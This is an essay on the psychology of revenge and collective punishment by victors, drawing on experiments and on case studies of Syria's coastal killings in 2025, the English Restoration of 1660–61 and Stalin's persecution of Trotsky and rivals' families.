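McCullough (2015), in *What Does Revenge Want?*, argues that "revenge wants deterrence". Deterrence could explain why people have an appetite for revenge even if they aren't thinking about it when they act. Crockett and colleagues mention evolutionary models in which punishment works by leaving cheats worse off, whether or not the cheats notice. An appetite that evolved in that way would persist even when there was nobody left to deter.

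The punishers' accounts of their own motives were unreliable. When Crockett's team asked the men why they had punished, they rated deterrence at 3.06 out of 5 on average and retribution at 1.75. Those who said they cared about deterrence did spend more when the target would find out. But the men's retribution ratings were unrelated to what they spent on hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.02). A victor's claim that harsh measures are meant only to deter is therefore weak evidence against a retributive motive, even if the victor believes it.

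### Whether the wish wears off

If the pleasure of revenge fades quickly, people may stop wanting revenge or may want more of it, as gamblers do. *The Pleasure of Revenge Predicts Both Vengeful and Benevolent Motivations* (Dyduch-Hazar, Mrozinski and Golec de Zavala, 2024) reports three studies of 860 people, whose mood improved after revenge. The more pleasure people felt, the more they wanted further revenge on the same person. Some also felt more goodwill towards that person, but less consistently. People who enjoy revenge may already be more vengeful, so the pleasure may not have caused the wish for more. Mitschke's thesis on how avengers react to an opponent's face also links the pleasure of seeing a punishment work to theories in which aggression becomes a habit because it is rewarding.

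Other noise-blast experiments suggest that revenge can satisfy the person who takes it. Players who saw on video that their opponent was in pain chose milder blasts afterwards, whereas seeing an angry face made no difference. Victors who punish through camps and officials may never be satisfied in this way, because they may not see their enemies' pain.

Fudenberg and Pathak's experiment comes closest to showing what happens when people can keep punishing. In five sessions the players went through ten rounds twice, and in all five the share who punished per round was lower the second time, by 2 to 17 percentage points. In three of those sessions players also contributed more in the second ten rounds, so they had less to punish. In the other two they contributed less but still punished less. Their desire to punish may have faded, or they may have come to see low contributions as normal.

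## Punishing a group for what some of its members did

In the experiments described so far, the punisher usually knew who had done the wrong. Victors often don't know who the culprits are, or can't reach them because they have died or fled. They may then punish other people from the same side, such as a culprit's relatives or everyone who shares his religion, so a whole population can suffer for what a few hundred people did. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids this, but the practice is old and common.

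### How a substitute becomes a target

Lickel, Miller and colleagues (2006), in *Vicarious Retribution*, proposed a model of how this happens. Retribution is "vicarious" when the avenger was not harmed in the original attack and the target did not carry it out. Suppose a soldier hears that enemy fighters have killed men from his army in another city. In the model, he comes to attack an uninvolved person in four steps:

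1. He identifies with the dead. He regards them as his own people, so he is angry although nobody attacked him. He may also feel that the attack has humiliated his side, or that its customs oblige him to hit back.
2. He sees the enemy as a unit. He treats the killers as representatives of their group. People do this more readily when a group looks tight-knit, with shared goals and frequent contact, a quality that psychologists call "entitativity".
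3. He infers blame. He decides that other members of the group helped the killers, or could have stopped them and did not.
4. He chooses a substitute. The members now seem interchangeable, so if he cannot find the killers he will settle for somebody else from their group.

In *Any of Them Will Do*, Vasquez, Welborne and colleagues tested parts of the model on 358 pupils aged 11 to 16 in London, some of whom said they belonged to gangs. The pupils imagined that a rival group had attacked a friend and said whether they would take revenge on other members if they could not find the attacker. Pupils were more willing if they saw the rival group as tight-knit (a correlation of 0.29) and slightly more willing if they identified strongly with their own group (0.16). Once the researchers allowed for how tight-knit the rivals seemed, identification no longer predicted willingness. This suggests that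 seeing the enemy as a unit matters more than loyalty to one's own side. However, a survey cannot show whether pupils saw their rivals as tight-knit before they became willing to take revenge, and conflict may itself make rivals look alike.

Experiments give better evidence that people are more willing to punish a whole group when it looks close-knit, even if they have no grievance of their own. In *Why we sometimes punish the innocent* (Pereira and van Prooijen, 2018), 62 Dutch students watched an actor make an obscene gesture behind a researcher's back. In some sessions the actor had two companions. Students' support for punishing the whole group averaged 2.46 when the three men wore matching hockey sweaters and greeted each other as friends, and 1.71 when they dressed casually and behaved as strangers. Support for punishing the actor when he was alone averaged 2.52, almost the same as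 for the close-knit group. Each version had only about 20 students, but two larger online experiments also found more support for punishing a close-knit group.

### Hitting the offender's teammate

In the model, the avenger blames the person he attacks. Cushman, Durwin and Lively (2012), in *Revenge without responsibility?*, suspected that revenge does not require this blame, and tested the idea on baseball fans. A pitcher sometimes throws the ball at an opposing batter on purpose. The ball travels at 80 to 100 miles an hour, can break bones and once killed a player. The batter's team often retaliates by hitting a batter from the pitcher's team, usually not the pitcher himself. The researchers asked fans outside stadiums in Boston and New York to judge invented incidents of this kind.

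| What the retaliating pitcher does | Fans who found it morally acceptable |
|---|---|
| Hits a player from a third, uninvolved team | 19% |
| Hits a teammate of the offender | 44% in one survey, 39% in another |
| Hits the offender himself | 70% |
| Plays for the fan's own team and hits a teammate of the offender | 67% |
| Hits a player from the fan's own team, whose teammate was the offender | 43% |

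Fans therefore cared whether the target belonged to the offender's team, and they were more lenient when their own side was taking revenge. Cushman and colleagues then asked 131 fans online whether the teammate was morally responsible for the first injury. Although 61 per cent accepted hitting him, only 18 per cent held him responsible. Even among those who accepted hitting him, 70 per cent said he was not responsible.

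The order of the questions also mattered. When fans judged the retaliation first, those who accepted it were more likely to then blame the teammate (a correlation of 0.46). When they judged his responsibility first, the two answers were almost unrelated (0.05). Cushman and colleagues infer that people who have approved a punishment then blame its target to justify it.

If the fans did not think the teammate deserved to be hit, their approval was not retributive in the strict sense. They may have been following the custom of the game. Retaliation against substitutes can also be useful where rival clans live without a state. A clan that expects to lose any one of its men for a killing has a reason to restrain them all. This deterrent seems fairly weak in baseball. Batters were about 15 per cent more likely to be hit in the league where pitchers did not bat and opponents could take revenge only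 on the pitchers' teammates.

### What victory changes

A victor may therefore punish uninvolved people because he thinks the whole group is guilty, or he may retaliate against them without thinking so. After a victory, collective blame seems more likely to grow than retaliation without blame. Such retaliation is most useful as a warning to a group that can still control its members and launch attacks. A beaten group may be able to do neither, but the victor can still believe it is guilty.

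Victory also removes one reason for restraint, the enemy's ability to retaliate. Newheiser and Dovidio (2015) point out in *High outgroup entitativity can inhibit intergroup retribution* that people see a tight-knit enemy as especially deserving of punishment, but also as especially able to hit back. In their experiment, people took revenge on a tight-knit group that had provoked them only when it could not retaliate. By this logic, people may start to punish such a group after defeating it, even though they were just as angry with it during the war.

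Other evidence suggests that blame itself may grow. According to *Increasing Perceived Outgroup Heterogeneity Following Exposure to Extreme Violence* (2025), people exposed to political violence often come to see members of the other side as more alike. If baseball fans find blame to justify a punishment they have already approved, officials who have punished a village may also convince themselves that it was guilty. A state can then record that guilt and even extend it to children, as China and North Korea did.

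Collective blame may also lessen after a victory, because defeat scatters an enemy and a scattered group looks less like a unit. But Newheiser and Dovidio also found that people in a worse mood were more aggressive towards a loosely knit group that had provoked them, so scattering may not protect the losers. No study cited here followed real victors over time, so the prediction rests on short experiments.

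The victor's own side may also reward people who attack the losers. Otsubo and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Intergroup Aggressors*, asked 340 Japanese adults to read about a game between two teams and rate a teammate who spent points to reduce the other team's prize. His rating averaged 6.26 out of 9 when the teams were competing for one prize and his own team got the points he took. When the teams were competing but his attack only hurt the rivals, his rating averaged 5.08, not reliably higher than the 4.78 he got when the teams weren't competing.

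Harming a rival gained the attacker extra respect only if his side profited. This suggests that a victor's followers would admire someone who seizes land and shares it more than someone who burns a farm. However, participants who themselves chose to attack the rivals rated the attacker more highly in every version, and those who gave more to their own team did not rate him any lower. Cruelty that brings no gain may therefore still earn approval in a militia full of men who attack the losers, without much objection from the others.

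### Pointing out hypocrisy and offering apologies

Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018), in *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, tested eight short videos meant to reduce collective blame. In the weeks after Islamist bombers attacked Brussels Airport, 1,765 non-Muslim Americans watched one of the videos or none, then rated how responsible "Muslims in general" were for the bombing, from 0 to 100. Those who saw no video gave an average rating of 29.8. Only one video reduced this significantly, to 20.7. In it, a Muslim American woman said that people blame all Muslims for Muslim extremists but do not blame all Christians for Christian ones.

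Two videos emphasising the variety among Muslims made no significant difference to blame, although under the model, people should blame a group less when it looks less like a unit. Bruneau and colleagues warn against rejecting an idea because one video failed. Blame was easier to raise than to lower. A video in which a Syrian-born woman called Islam backward and violent raised average blame to 40.1.

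The hypocrisy video did not directly change support for policies such as banning new mosques. Bruneau and colleagues later built an interactive exercise around the same argument, and it reduced hostile attitudes and behaviour. The equivalent for a victor would be asking him whether his whole side should answer for its worst members. That could work on a soldier who believes in judging individuals, but would have little effect on one who thinks his side has done nothing wrong.

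Groups can also try to separate themselves from the culprits by apologising. In *Collective Apologies Moderate the Effects of Justice Concerns*, Berent, Pereira and Falomir-Pichastor (2017) told 96 people that unidentified members of an ice-hockey fan club had badly injured two rival supporters. Some also read that the club's spokesman had apologised. Among people who cared a lot about the victims, support for punishing the entire club was about 5.8 out of 7 without an apology and 4.4 with one. The apology made no difference among people who cared less, who were not very punitive even without one.

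In the largest of three experiments, 336 Americans read about a mob that had attacked an embassy. When the mob had killed four people, an apology from the president of the mob's country reduced support for punishing that country from 3.68 to 3.08. When the mob had only done damage, the apology had no effect. Another experiment gave a borderline result that disappeared when the analysis included the 46 of 160 participants who had misremembered the story.

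The participants in these studies were all bystanders. Berent and colleagues note that victims are more suspicious of group apologies, and victors usually see themselves as victims. An apology also needs someone who can speak for the group, and after a defeat its leaders may be dead or in exile.

### The killings on Syria's coast in March 2025

In December 2024 a coalition of rebel groups overthrew Bashar al-Assad, whose family had ruled Syria since 1970. The Assads had relied on the Alawites, a religious minority that makes up about a tenth of the population, to staff the army and the intelligence services. In *Violations against civilians in the coastal and western-central regions* (2025), the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria explains that many Syrians therefore came to see all Alawites as complicit in Assad's crimes, although many Alawites were poor and had no influence.

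The new rulers promised not to take revenge. They declared an amnesty for conscripts the day after Assad fell, and opened centres where former soldiers could hand in their weapons and "settle" their status. Local officials said that 123,000 people did so in the coastal provinces of Latakia and Tartus. But revenge killings increased. On 23 January members of General Security, the new police force, raided the village of Fahel and killed 14 men, several of them former senior officers. Fahel is near where massacres killed at least a hundred people in 2012. Syrians for Truth and Justice's *Arbitrary and Extrajudicial Killings Target Civilians Ahead of Coastal Violence* (2025) reports that the usual excuse for killings in those months was "individual mistakes".

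On 6 March Assad loyalists attacked security forces who had come to arrest a man linked to the old government, then surrounded police stations and bases along the coast. They killed 238 soldiers and officers, according to the government inquiry reported in Kurdistan24's *Over 1,400 Civilians Killed in Syrian Coastal Tensions, Says Syrian Official*. Reinforcements arrived from other provinces, and a wave of massacres followed. The UN commission puts the dead at about 1,400, mostly civilians, and the government's inquiry counted at least 1,426. Ahram Online's *UN commission finds violence against Syria Alawites likely included 'war crimes'* cites a war monitor's count of more than 1,700.

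The commission interviewed more than 200 victims and witnesses. It concluded that members of government forces, and private individuals operating alongside them, had killed systematically in many places, but it found no evidence that the government had planned or ordered the killings. It also found that the loyalists had probably committed war crimes, including killing prisoners.

Parts of the model fit well. The reinforcements were responding to an attack on other people, and many of their victims had no known part in it. The New Region describes a report by Human Rights Watch and Syrian groups called "Are you Alawi?", a question about a person's group, not their actions. The UN commission says that forces at checkpoints had already been asking people about their sect and had called them "Alawi pigs". It describes the earlier attacks as revenge and links them to decades of torture, disappearances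 and massacres under Assad, which had mostly affected Sunni Muslims. This points to collective blame, though some of the killers may have cared only that their victims came from the other side.

According to UN News (2025), the vast majority of the victims were adult men. Blood feuds often follow a similar rule, in which any man of the killer's clan can be killed in his place. But men were also the most likely to be fighters, so the killers could have targeted them out of fear. Fear was reasonable, because the loyalists had at least 2,000 men and had cut several roads, while the government had only a few hundred police and fewer than 2,000 allied troops on the coast when the attack began. Fear cannot explain, however, why the victims also included children, elderly people and disabled people. Nor can it explain why the dead included some former soldiers who, according to the government's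 inquiry, had settled their status with the new authorities.

Greed explains some of the violence. Looting was widespread, and the UN's envoy had found in February that many armed groups still had their own sources of income. But the attackers also burned homes, which gained them nothing unless they meant to drive the owners away. Some filmed their killings and posted the videos online, perhaps expecting their own side to admire them or wanting to terrify other Alawites. Because these killings were made public, deterrence remains a possible motive.

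The weak chain of command probably explains the scale of the killing better than anything in the model. Dozens of factions had agreed to join one army only on 29 January, and some had long records of abuse. New police recruits had received two weeks of training. Sulla had to offer rewards and threaten people who sheltered his enemies, whereas Syria's leaders failed to restrain men who were willing to kill without orders. Private individuals joined in, and local revenge also played a part in Catalonia after Franco's victory. An unconstrained victor can be a militia commander whom the government cannot control.

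The government largely regained control by 10 March, and the worst killing stopped. The president had appointed an inquiry on 9 March, and in July it named 298 suspects from the military factions. This suggests that an authority above the avengers can limit revenge even while they are still angry. But Syrians for Truth and Justice's *Left to Their Fate* (2025) documents grave abuses of Alawite civilians in five provinces from 10 March to the end of June, and the UN commission reported in August that retaliatory attacks were continuing.

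## England, 1660 to 1661: a general pardon and the hanging of corpses

Syria's new rulers promised not to take revenge but could not hold their fighters to it. Charles II of England made a similar promise in 1660 and largely kept it, although he had a father to avenge. Parliament's army had beaten his father, Charles I, in the civil wars of the 1640s. A court set up by the House of Commons convicted Charles I of treason and had him beheaded in London on 30 January 1649. England became a republic, which the general Oliver Cromwell ruled as Lord Protector until he died in 1658. The republic soon collapsed, and in the spring of 1660 a newly elected Parliament invited Charles II to take the throne.

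### The pardon and its exceptions

Before he sailed, Charles promised a pardon in a declaration from Breda in the Netherlands. It covered everyone who returned to obedience within forty days, except anyone Parliament later excluded. He said he offered it because people who feared punishment would go on resisting him.

The members of the House of Commons needed the pardon too. British History Online's *The Convention Parliament*, a history first printed in 1742, records that they formally claimed it for themselves and the people they represented. A member named Lenthall said that whoever first drew his sword against the king was as guilty as whoever cut off his head. That standard would have condemned many of the people who had just restored the monarchy. The House had Lenthall arrested, and the Speaker reprimanded him.

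Charles approved the Act of Indemnity and Oblivion in August 1660. The act, published by British History Online as *An Act of Free and Generall Pardon Indempnity and Oblivion*, pardoned more than twenty years of treason, killing and other crimes committed on the orders of either side. For three years, anyone who maliciously used a name or insult that revived the memory of the conflict had to pay the person insulted £10 if the offender was a gentleman and 40 shillings if not. The pardon did not cover those who had plotted the Irish rebellion of 1641, or Catholic priests who had broken the laws against them.

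The Act also made exceptions for 104 individuals:

| Who they were | Number | What they faced |
|---|---|---|
| Living people accused of a direct part in the king's death, including two disguised men on the scaffold | 51 | Trial for treason |
| Dead people accused of the same | 24 | Loss of the property they had left |
| Six men who had sat on the king's court, and the republican Sir Arthur Haselrig | 7 | Penalties short of death |
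| Sir Henry Vane and John Lambert, republican leaders who took no part in the king's trial | 2 | No pardon at all |
| John Hutchinson and Francis Lassels | 2 | A lifelong ban from public office, and for Lassels a fine |
| Other prominent servants of the republic | 18 | Loss of the pardon if they took public office again |

### How Parliament bargained over the list

The Commons at first chose only a few men to punish. The *House of Commons Journal Volume 8*, on British History Online, records that on 15 May, before Charles had landed, they voted to condemn four dead men: Cromwell; John Bradshaw, who had presided over the king's trial; Henry Ireton, Cromwell's son-in-law and fellow general; and Thomas Pride, the colonel who had removed the trial's likely opponents from the Commons. In June the House began choosing "Seven Persons" among the living who were to lose their lives and property.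 A royal proclamation ordered the other suspects to surrender or be shut out of the pardon, and 19 men gave themselves up, hoping this would save them.

The House of Lords wanted more deaths. Lord Finch put its case to the Commons in August, in a speech summarised in the *House of Commons Journal*. He argued that the king's judges would plot at home or abroad if they lived, and that the country had to clear its name in the eyes of foreigners. He also argued that they deserved to die, saying that "Blood requires Blood" and citing the biblical story of the Gibeonites. God sends a famine because King Saul has massacred the Gibeonites, and it ends after Saul's successor lets them hang seven of Saul's descendants. Finch reasoned that if it was just to take the property of the men who had surrendered, as the Commons intended, it was just to take their lives.

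The Lords also wanted four men to die because the republic had executed four royalist peers. The *House of Lords Journal* for 7 August names one of their judges for each dead peer. Finch presented this as moderation because the Lords had asked for "no more than one apiece". To show that they had not been planning revenge, he said they had made the choice suddenly, at the table. But demanding one life for each dead peer reads more like retribution than moderation.

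Charles had already asked the Lords to spare everyone except the men directly guilty of killing his father. "I never thought of excepting any other", he told them on 27 July, in a speech printed in full in British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 11*. Without the promise from Breda, he said, neither he nor they would have been sitting there, and mercy was the surest way to prevent future trouble. Caesar had made much the same calculation. Charles also let the Act cancel large debts to the crown, against the Lords' advice.

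The two Houses then compromised. The Lords gave up their four extra victims on 25 August, although the *House of Lords Journal* records that the Earl of Derby, whose father was one of the executed peers, asked to register his dissent. The men who had surrendered would stand trial for their lives, but they could be executed only if Parliament passed another Act. Surrender therefore counted for more than guilt, and Finch had complained that some of those who would live were much guiltier than some who would die. Some of the judges may also have been less guilty than they looked. Peacey, in *The lies of the Regicides*, suggests from their testimony that some had attended the trial without thinking the king's death inevitable.

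### How many people died

In December 1660 Parliament passed a second law, *An Act for the Attainder of severall persons* (British History Online). Attainder declared a person a traitor and took away his property. The law accounts for 48 of the 49 living people whom the first Act had named. It lists 29 who had been convicted, ten of them already executed, and 19 who had fled. The 49th, Thomas Wogan, was in custody and later escaped. Most of the 19 convicted men who were not executed died in prison. *‘Blood will have Blood’* (2023), a study of how the press covered the trials, gives 27 convictions instead of 29.

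The ten executions took place in October. The executioner hanged each man, cut him down alive, disembowelled him, and beheaded and quartered him. *1660 Trial and Execution of the Regicides* quotes the diarist Samuel Pepys, who watched the first execution and called it blood shed "in revenge for the blood of the King". After eight deaths at Charing Cross, residents complained to the king about the stench of burning bowels, and the last two men died at Tyburn, the usual place of execution. *‘Blood will have Blood’* argues that the executions and the widely printed dying speeches won public sympathy for the condemned and strengthened the opposition. In 1662 Charles warned Parliament that republicans still hoped for another revolution.

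The crown also hunted the men who had fled. Three hid in New England, where colonists protected them. In the Netherlands, the English ambassador arranged the capture of John Okey, Miles Corbet and John Barkstead, and the crown executed them in April 1662. It did not need to try them, because the attainder law had already declared them guilty. The crown executed Vane in June, although he had refused to take part in the king's trial. In 1664 a royalist murdered John Lisle, another fugitive, in Switzerland. In all, the crown executed 13 people for the king's death, as well as Vane, in a country of about five million.

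Little, in *Oliver Cromwell and the Regicides*, calls the Restoration a "revengers' tragedy" and says that the politics of revenge had free rein after 1660. That is true for the men on the list, but the limits on the list's length held. Charles was far from an unconstrained victor. He had come home without a foreign army, and he depended on a Parliament full of his father's former opponents and on soldiers whose back pay he had promised.

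### Digging up Cromwell

The first Act excluded the four dead men from the pardon, and the second made them traitors "as if" they had been convicted while alive. On 4 December 1660, while Parliament was still considering the second, the Commons ordered officials to dig up the four bodies, drag them to Tyburn, hang them in their coffins "for some time" and bury them under the gallows, according to the *House of Commons Journal*. The Lords agreed. The final order of 8 December gave the work to the common executioner and asked the Dean of Westminster to lend his staff, since the republic had buried its leaders among the kings in Westminster Abbey.

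According to *Cromwell's Body*, officials searched the abbey in January 1661 and produced three corpses. On 30 January, the twelfth anniversary of Charles I's death, the executioner hanged and then beheaded them at Tyburn. The authorities put the heads on poles above Westminster Hall, where the king had stood trial. They never carried out the order against Pride.

### What the hanging could achieve

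The choice of targets is consistent with a desire to give enemies what they deserved. Parliament picked the most prominent of the 24 dead men and copied the punishment of living traitors, including dragging them to the gallows on a hurdle. Cromwell could no longer suffer, but Parliament evidently thought he deserved to lose his honour.

Profit does not explain the hanging. The attainder law gave the dead men's lands to the king, or in some cases back to royalists who had lost them, and would have done so even if the bodies had stayed in their tombs. Parliament also did not need a public hanging to stop Cromwell's tomb from becoming a shrine. Workmen could have moved the coffin at night and buried it in an unmarked grave.

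Parliament wanted the hanging to send a message. It chose a public place, and the attainder law made 30 January, the anniversary of Charles I's execution, a yearly day of fasting. Parliament's order set no date, but officials hanged the corpses on that anniversary, which made the message plainer. The message was only partly a threat. A man considering rebellion in 1661 had already seen what the executioner did to living traitors, so a hanged corpse could have added little to his fear, though it might have worried someone who cared most about how posterity would remember him.

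The law's preamble suggests that the punishment was also meant for a foreign audience. In it, Parliament complained that enemies abroad blamed the whole English nation for the act of "a few Miscreants". Parliament responded much as the fan club's spokesman did in the experiment by Berent and colleagues, by separating the group from its culprits. Hanging the chief culprits made that separation visible. This motive was instrumental, but its aim was to protect the reputation of the living, which didn't require frightening anyone.

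Religious belief about the body is harder to find in the record. Christians expected the dead to rise again, and some may have hoped that a mutilated traitor would fare worse, but neither the orders nor the attainder law mentions the fate of the dead men's souls. The religious fears in these documents concern the nation. The yearly fast was meant to persuade God not to punish the English or their descendants for the king's blood. Finch's text called for fresh blood, which a corpse could not supply. Following the story of the Gibeonites literally would have meant punishing Cromwell's children, but Parliament left his son Richard, who had briefly succeeded him as Lord Protector, off the list of exceptions to the pardon.

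The hanging gave royalists satisfaction. Bowen, in *Reviling Regicides*, shows that songs, poems and newsbooks had been portraying Cromwell and the king's other judges as beasts since 1649. *Execution of Deceased Regicides* quotes the diarist John Evelyn, who saw the "inscrutable judgments of God" in the dragging of the bodies from their "superb tombs", and another diarist who wrote that people crowded to see Cromwell when the vault was opened. Members of Parliament who had served the republic may also have welcomed the chance to prove their loyalty by punishing Cromwell, who was dead and could not bring up their past service.

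The dead were also easy to punish. They needed no jailer, they could not win over the crowd with a dying speech, and hanging them broke no promise. The dates suggest, however, that Parliament's main reason was not to satisfy a demand for revenge that the pardon had left unmet. The Commons condemned the four dead men in May 1660, at the start of their work on the pardon and three months before the Lords lost the argument over extra victims. They ordered the hanging after ten men had been executed, and the crown executed four more afterwards. At most, the spectacle made it easier to leave the 19 convicted men in prison, though this is not stated in any of these records.

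### A pope, a bomb plot and a photograph

Other victors have punished the dead for more obviously practical reasons. In 897 Pope Stephen VI put the corpse of an earlier pope, Formosus, on trial. His men dug up the body, dressed it in papal robes and sat it on a throne, and a deacon answered the charges on its behalf. The court found Formosus guilty of perjury and of moving from one bishopric to another, which church law forbade. It cancelled his ordinations, and Stephen's men cut off the fingers he had used for blessings and threw the body into the Tiber. Cancelling the ordinations helped Stephen, who had also moved between bishoprics. Formosus had first made him a bishop, so the ruling removed that objection to his election. It also stripped living clergy of their posts. The spectacle appalled many Romans, and within months Stephen's opponents had imprisoned and strangled him.

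The Nazis preferred to leave no remains for people to see. On the night of 20 July 1944, after a bomb had failed to kill Hitler, soldiers shot four of the officers behind the plot and buried them in a Berlin churchyard. The SS soon dug them up, burned them and scattered the ashes over fields. Its leader, Heinrich Himmler, wanted no grave that could keep their memory alive. In 1987 the Soviet Union had the same worry that Hess's belongings could keep his memory alive. The Nazi regime went on to execute many more conspirators and arrest their relatives.

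Soviet censors removed dead enemies from the record instead of punishing their corpses. One well-known photograph showed Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police, walking beside Stalin at a canal. After Yezhov's execution in 1940, retouchers painted water where he had stood. Stalin had killed many of the people erased from pictures, so the erasure added to their punishment rather than replacing it. It also hid the awkward fact that he had promoted and trusted men he later called traitors. Erasing an enemy is weaker evidence of retribution than displaying his corpse, because a victor who wants people to see that an enemy got what he deserved has no reason to pretend that the enemy never existed.

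Punishing the dead did not replace punishing the living in any of the four cases, although England came closest. Nobody can deter or disable a corpse, so each victor must have wanted something else. Stephen wanted a legal result, and the Nazis and Stalin wanted to control what people remembered. Parliament had already secured the property and the legal verdict before the executioner opened a coffin, and it could have emptied the tombs quietly. That leaves the wish to clear the nation's name, which explains why the hanging was public, and the wish to see Cromwell hang, which better explains why a corpse seemed worth hanging at all in January 1661.

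## Stalin's pursuit of Trotsky and other beaten rivals

Joseph Stalin pursued his beaten rival Leon Trotsky for more than twelve years, through four foreign countries, and his police killed several of Trotsky's relatives during that time. Charles II's government, by comparison, had finished with most of his father's judges within two years. Trotsky had helped to lead the Bolshevik seizure of power in Russia in 1917 and then built the Red Army. When Vladimir Lenin, the founder of the Soviet state, died in January 1924, Trotsky was the most famous of his possible successors. Stalin was less known, but as general secretary of the Communist Party he chose the officials who ran it.

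### From army chief to exile

Trotsky was most dangerous while he ran the army. Stalin and two other leaders, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, campaigned against him, and he gave up the post in January 1925 without trying to use the soldiers against them. Zinoviev and Kamenev then quarrelled with Stalin and joined Trotsky in opposition. The party expelled all three at the end of 1927, and Zinoviev and Kamenev immediately begged for readmission.

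In January 1928 Stalin banished Trotsky and about thirty of his most active supporters from Moscow. The opposition was already collapsing. *A Critical Survey of Bolshevism*, a hostile biography of Stalin by the former French communist Boris Souvarine, gives the party's own figures. By 1 February the party had accused 5,755 members of deviating from its line and expelled 3,258, and 3,381 had recanted. Several of Trotsky's best-known allies recanted that spring. Stalin let the exiles write to one another fairly freely because he could learn from their letters who was wavering.

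| Date | What Stalin's government did | What Trotsky could still do |
|---|---|---|
| January 1925 | Took the army away from him | Appeal to many officers and young party members |
| January 1928 | Banished him to Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan | Write to a shrinking circle of banished supporters |
| February 1929 | Deported him to Turkey | Publish abroad, with few readers left at home |
| 1936 to 1938 | Made him the chief villain of three trials in Moscow | Answer in the foreign press, while his Soviet followers were in camps or dead |
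| 1940 | Killed him in Mexico | Lead a few thousand followers scattered over many countries |

The measures became harsher as Trotsky became weaker. That points to retribution only if he really was harmless and Stalin knew it.

### The absent defendant

In August 1936 Zinoviev, Kamenev and 14 others confessed in a Moscow courtroom to plotting with Trotsky to murder Stalin. The court sentenced all of them to death and ordered the arrest of Trotsky and his elder son, Lev Sedov, if they ever entered Soviet territory. Two more trials followed, in January 1937 and March 1938, and at both, prosecutors again named Trotsky as the organiser. Recanting had saved hardly any of the former oppositionists. Georgy Pyatakov, who had given up the opposition in February 1928, helped run Soviet heavy industry for years before the state shot him.

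Trotsky was living in Norway during the first trial. The Norwegian government, under Soviet pressure, interned him and in December put him on a ship to Mexico. In the journal he kept that winter, Trotsky (1941) wrote that Stalin struck "not at the ideas of his opponent, but at his skull".

Trotsky's family had suffered before the trials began. Deutscher (1959), reviewing Trotsky's 1935 diary in *Trotskij vid ett lågvattenmärke*, lists its losses up to then. Trotsky's first wife and two sons-in-law were in Siberia or about to be sent there, and both his daughters were dead. One of them, Zinaida, had gone abroad to see him in 1931, taking her son and leaving her daughter behind. The Soviet government would not let her back in, and she killed herself in Berlin in January 1933.

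The fates of Trotsky's two sons are the most useful evidence for judging Stalin's motive. Lev Sedov helped lead his father's movement from Paris, where he died in February 1938 after an operation. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet agents killed him. If they did, the murder had an obvious political use. The younger son, Sergei, was an engineer who kept out of politics and stayed in Moscow. The police arrested him in 1935 and shot him in October 1937. They did not announce the execution, and Trotsky died without knowing for certain what had happened to him.

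Stalin's agents also pursued Trotsky's staff. One secretary, Georgy Butov, died in a Soviet prison in 1928 after a hunger strike. Erwin Wolf, who had worked for Trotsky in Norway, disappeared in Spain in 1937, and Rudolf Klement disappeared in Paris the next year.

### Two attempts in Mexico

In 1939 Stalin gave the task of killing Trotsky to Pavel Sudoplatov, an officer of the NKVD, the secret police. Sudoplatov recalled in his memoirs that Stalin wanted it done before war broke out and thought Trotsky's movement had no other important leader. On 24 May 1940 a group of gunmen led by the painter David Alfaro Siqueiros broke into Trotsky's house outside Mexico City and fired into his bedroom. Trotsky and his wife, Natalia Sedova, lay on the floor and survived. On 20 August Ramón Mercader, a Spanish communist who had gained the household's trust under a false name, hit Trotsky on the head with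 an ice axe. Trotsky died the next day.

The Soviet government denied involvement in Trotsky's murder, and Mercader posed as a disappointed follower. This secrecy is weak evidence that the motive was retribution, because few of Trotsky's supporters can have doubted who sent Mercader, and a secret killing removes an opponent as effectively as a public one.

### Bukharin and the wives of "traitors"

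Nikolai Bukharin helped Stalin defeat Trotsky. In 1928 he objected when Stalin took grain from the peasants by force, and by the end of 1929 he had lost his seat in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He recanted and later edited a government newspaper. The police arrested him in February 1937. From prison he wrote to Stalin offering to go to America and campaign against Trotsky, with his wife staying behind as a hostage. Stalin had him tried and shot in March 1938.

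The punishment of Bukharin's family began before his trial and lasted long after his death. *The Forgotten Five Per Cent* (Ilic 2006) describes how Stalin ordered the expulsion from Moscow of the wives of 13 "convicted leaders" on 19 June 1937, nine months before Bukharin's trial. Bukharin's wife, Anna Larina, could choose between five distant towns, and the police arrested her in the one she chose. She was held in the camps until 1945 and then in exile for years. Her son was a baby when they were separated, and she did not see him again until 1956.

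That August the NKVD turned such cases into a system with Order No. 00486, which covered the wives of men whom the highest military courts had condemned as traitors or "Right-Trotskyist" spies since August 1936. It worked as follows:

- A wife went to a labour camp for five to eight years as "socially harmful". Unmarried partners counted as wives, and so did divorced women who had known of their husband's supposed crimes and kept quiet.
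- Women who were pregnant, breastfeeding, elderly or seriously ill stayed at home under watch. The police were to arrest the sick ones as soon as they recovered.
- A wife who had denounced her husband to the authorities went free.

A memorandum to Stalin in October 1938 reported more than 18,000 arrests under the order, including over 3,000 in Moscow. Memorial, a Russian society that documents Soviet repression, has since listed 7,259 women sent to a single women's camp at Akmolinsk in Kazakhstan. These numbers are small beside the Great Terror as a whole. Ilic gives the official count of executions in 1937 and 1938 as 681,692, and Meduza's *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (2017) puts it above 700,000.

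The order served a practical purpose by giving wives a reason to inform. Vyacheslav Molotov, who headed the Soviet government at the time, said in old age that the state had also arrested families to isolate them and stop them spreading complaints. He still defended the policy, although his own wife had been imprisoned by Stalin in 1949. The wish to silence families would explain why the much larger campaign of 1937 against former rich peasants and criminals left most families at liberty, since a general's widow had better connections than a peasant's. It does not explain terms of up to eight years for women who had said nothing. The exemption for informers suggests that the NKVD treated a wife's failure to inform as guilt.

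The police also applied the order to the families of people arrested in campaigns against Poles and other nationalities, and soon ran short of prison space and orphanage beds. These shortages limited the order's scope, but not for long enough to help most of the women. In November 1937 Yezhov, still head of the NKVD, began sending the wives of men arrested in those campaigns into exile instead of the camps. An order of October 1938 restricted arrests to women whom the police considered politically suspect in their own right.

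### The case that it was strategy

Political scientists explain many purges without appealing to hatred. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers wait to purge powerful rivals until those rivals are temporarily weak. A ruler most needs to get rid of them when they are close to overthrowing him, but attacking them then is also most likely to provoke a coup.

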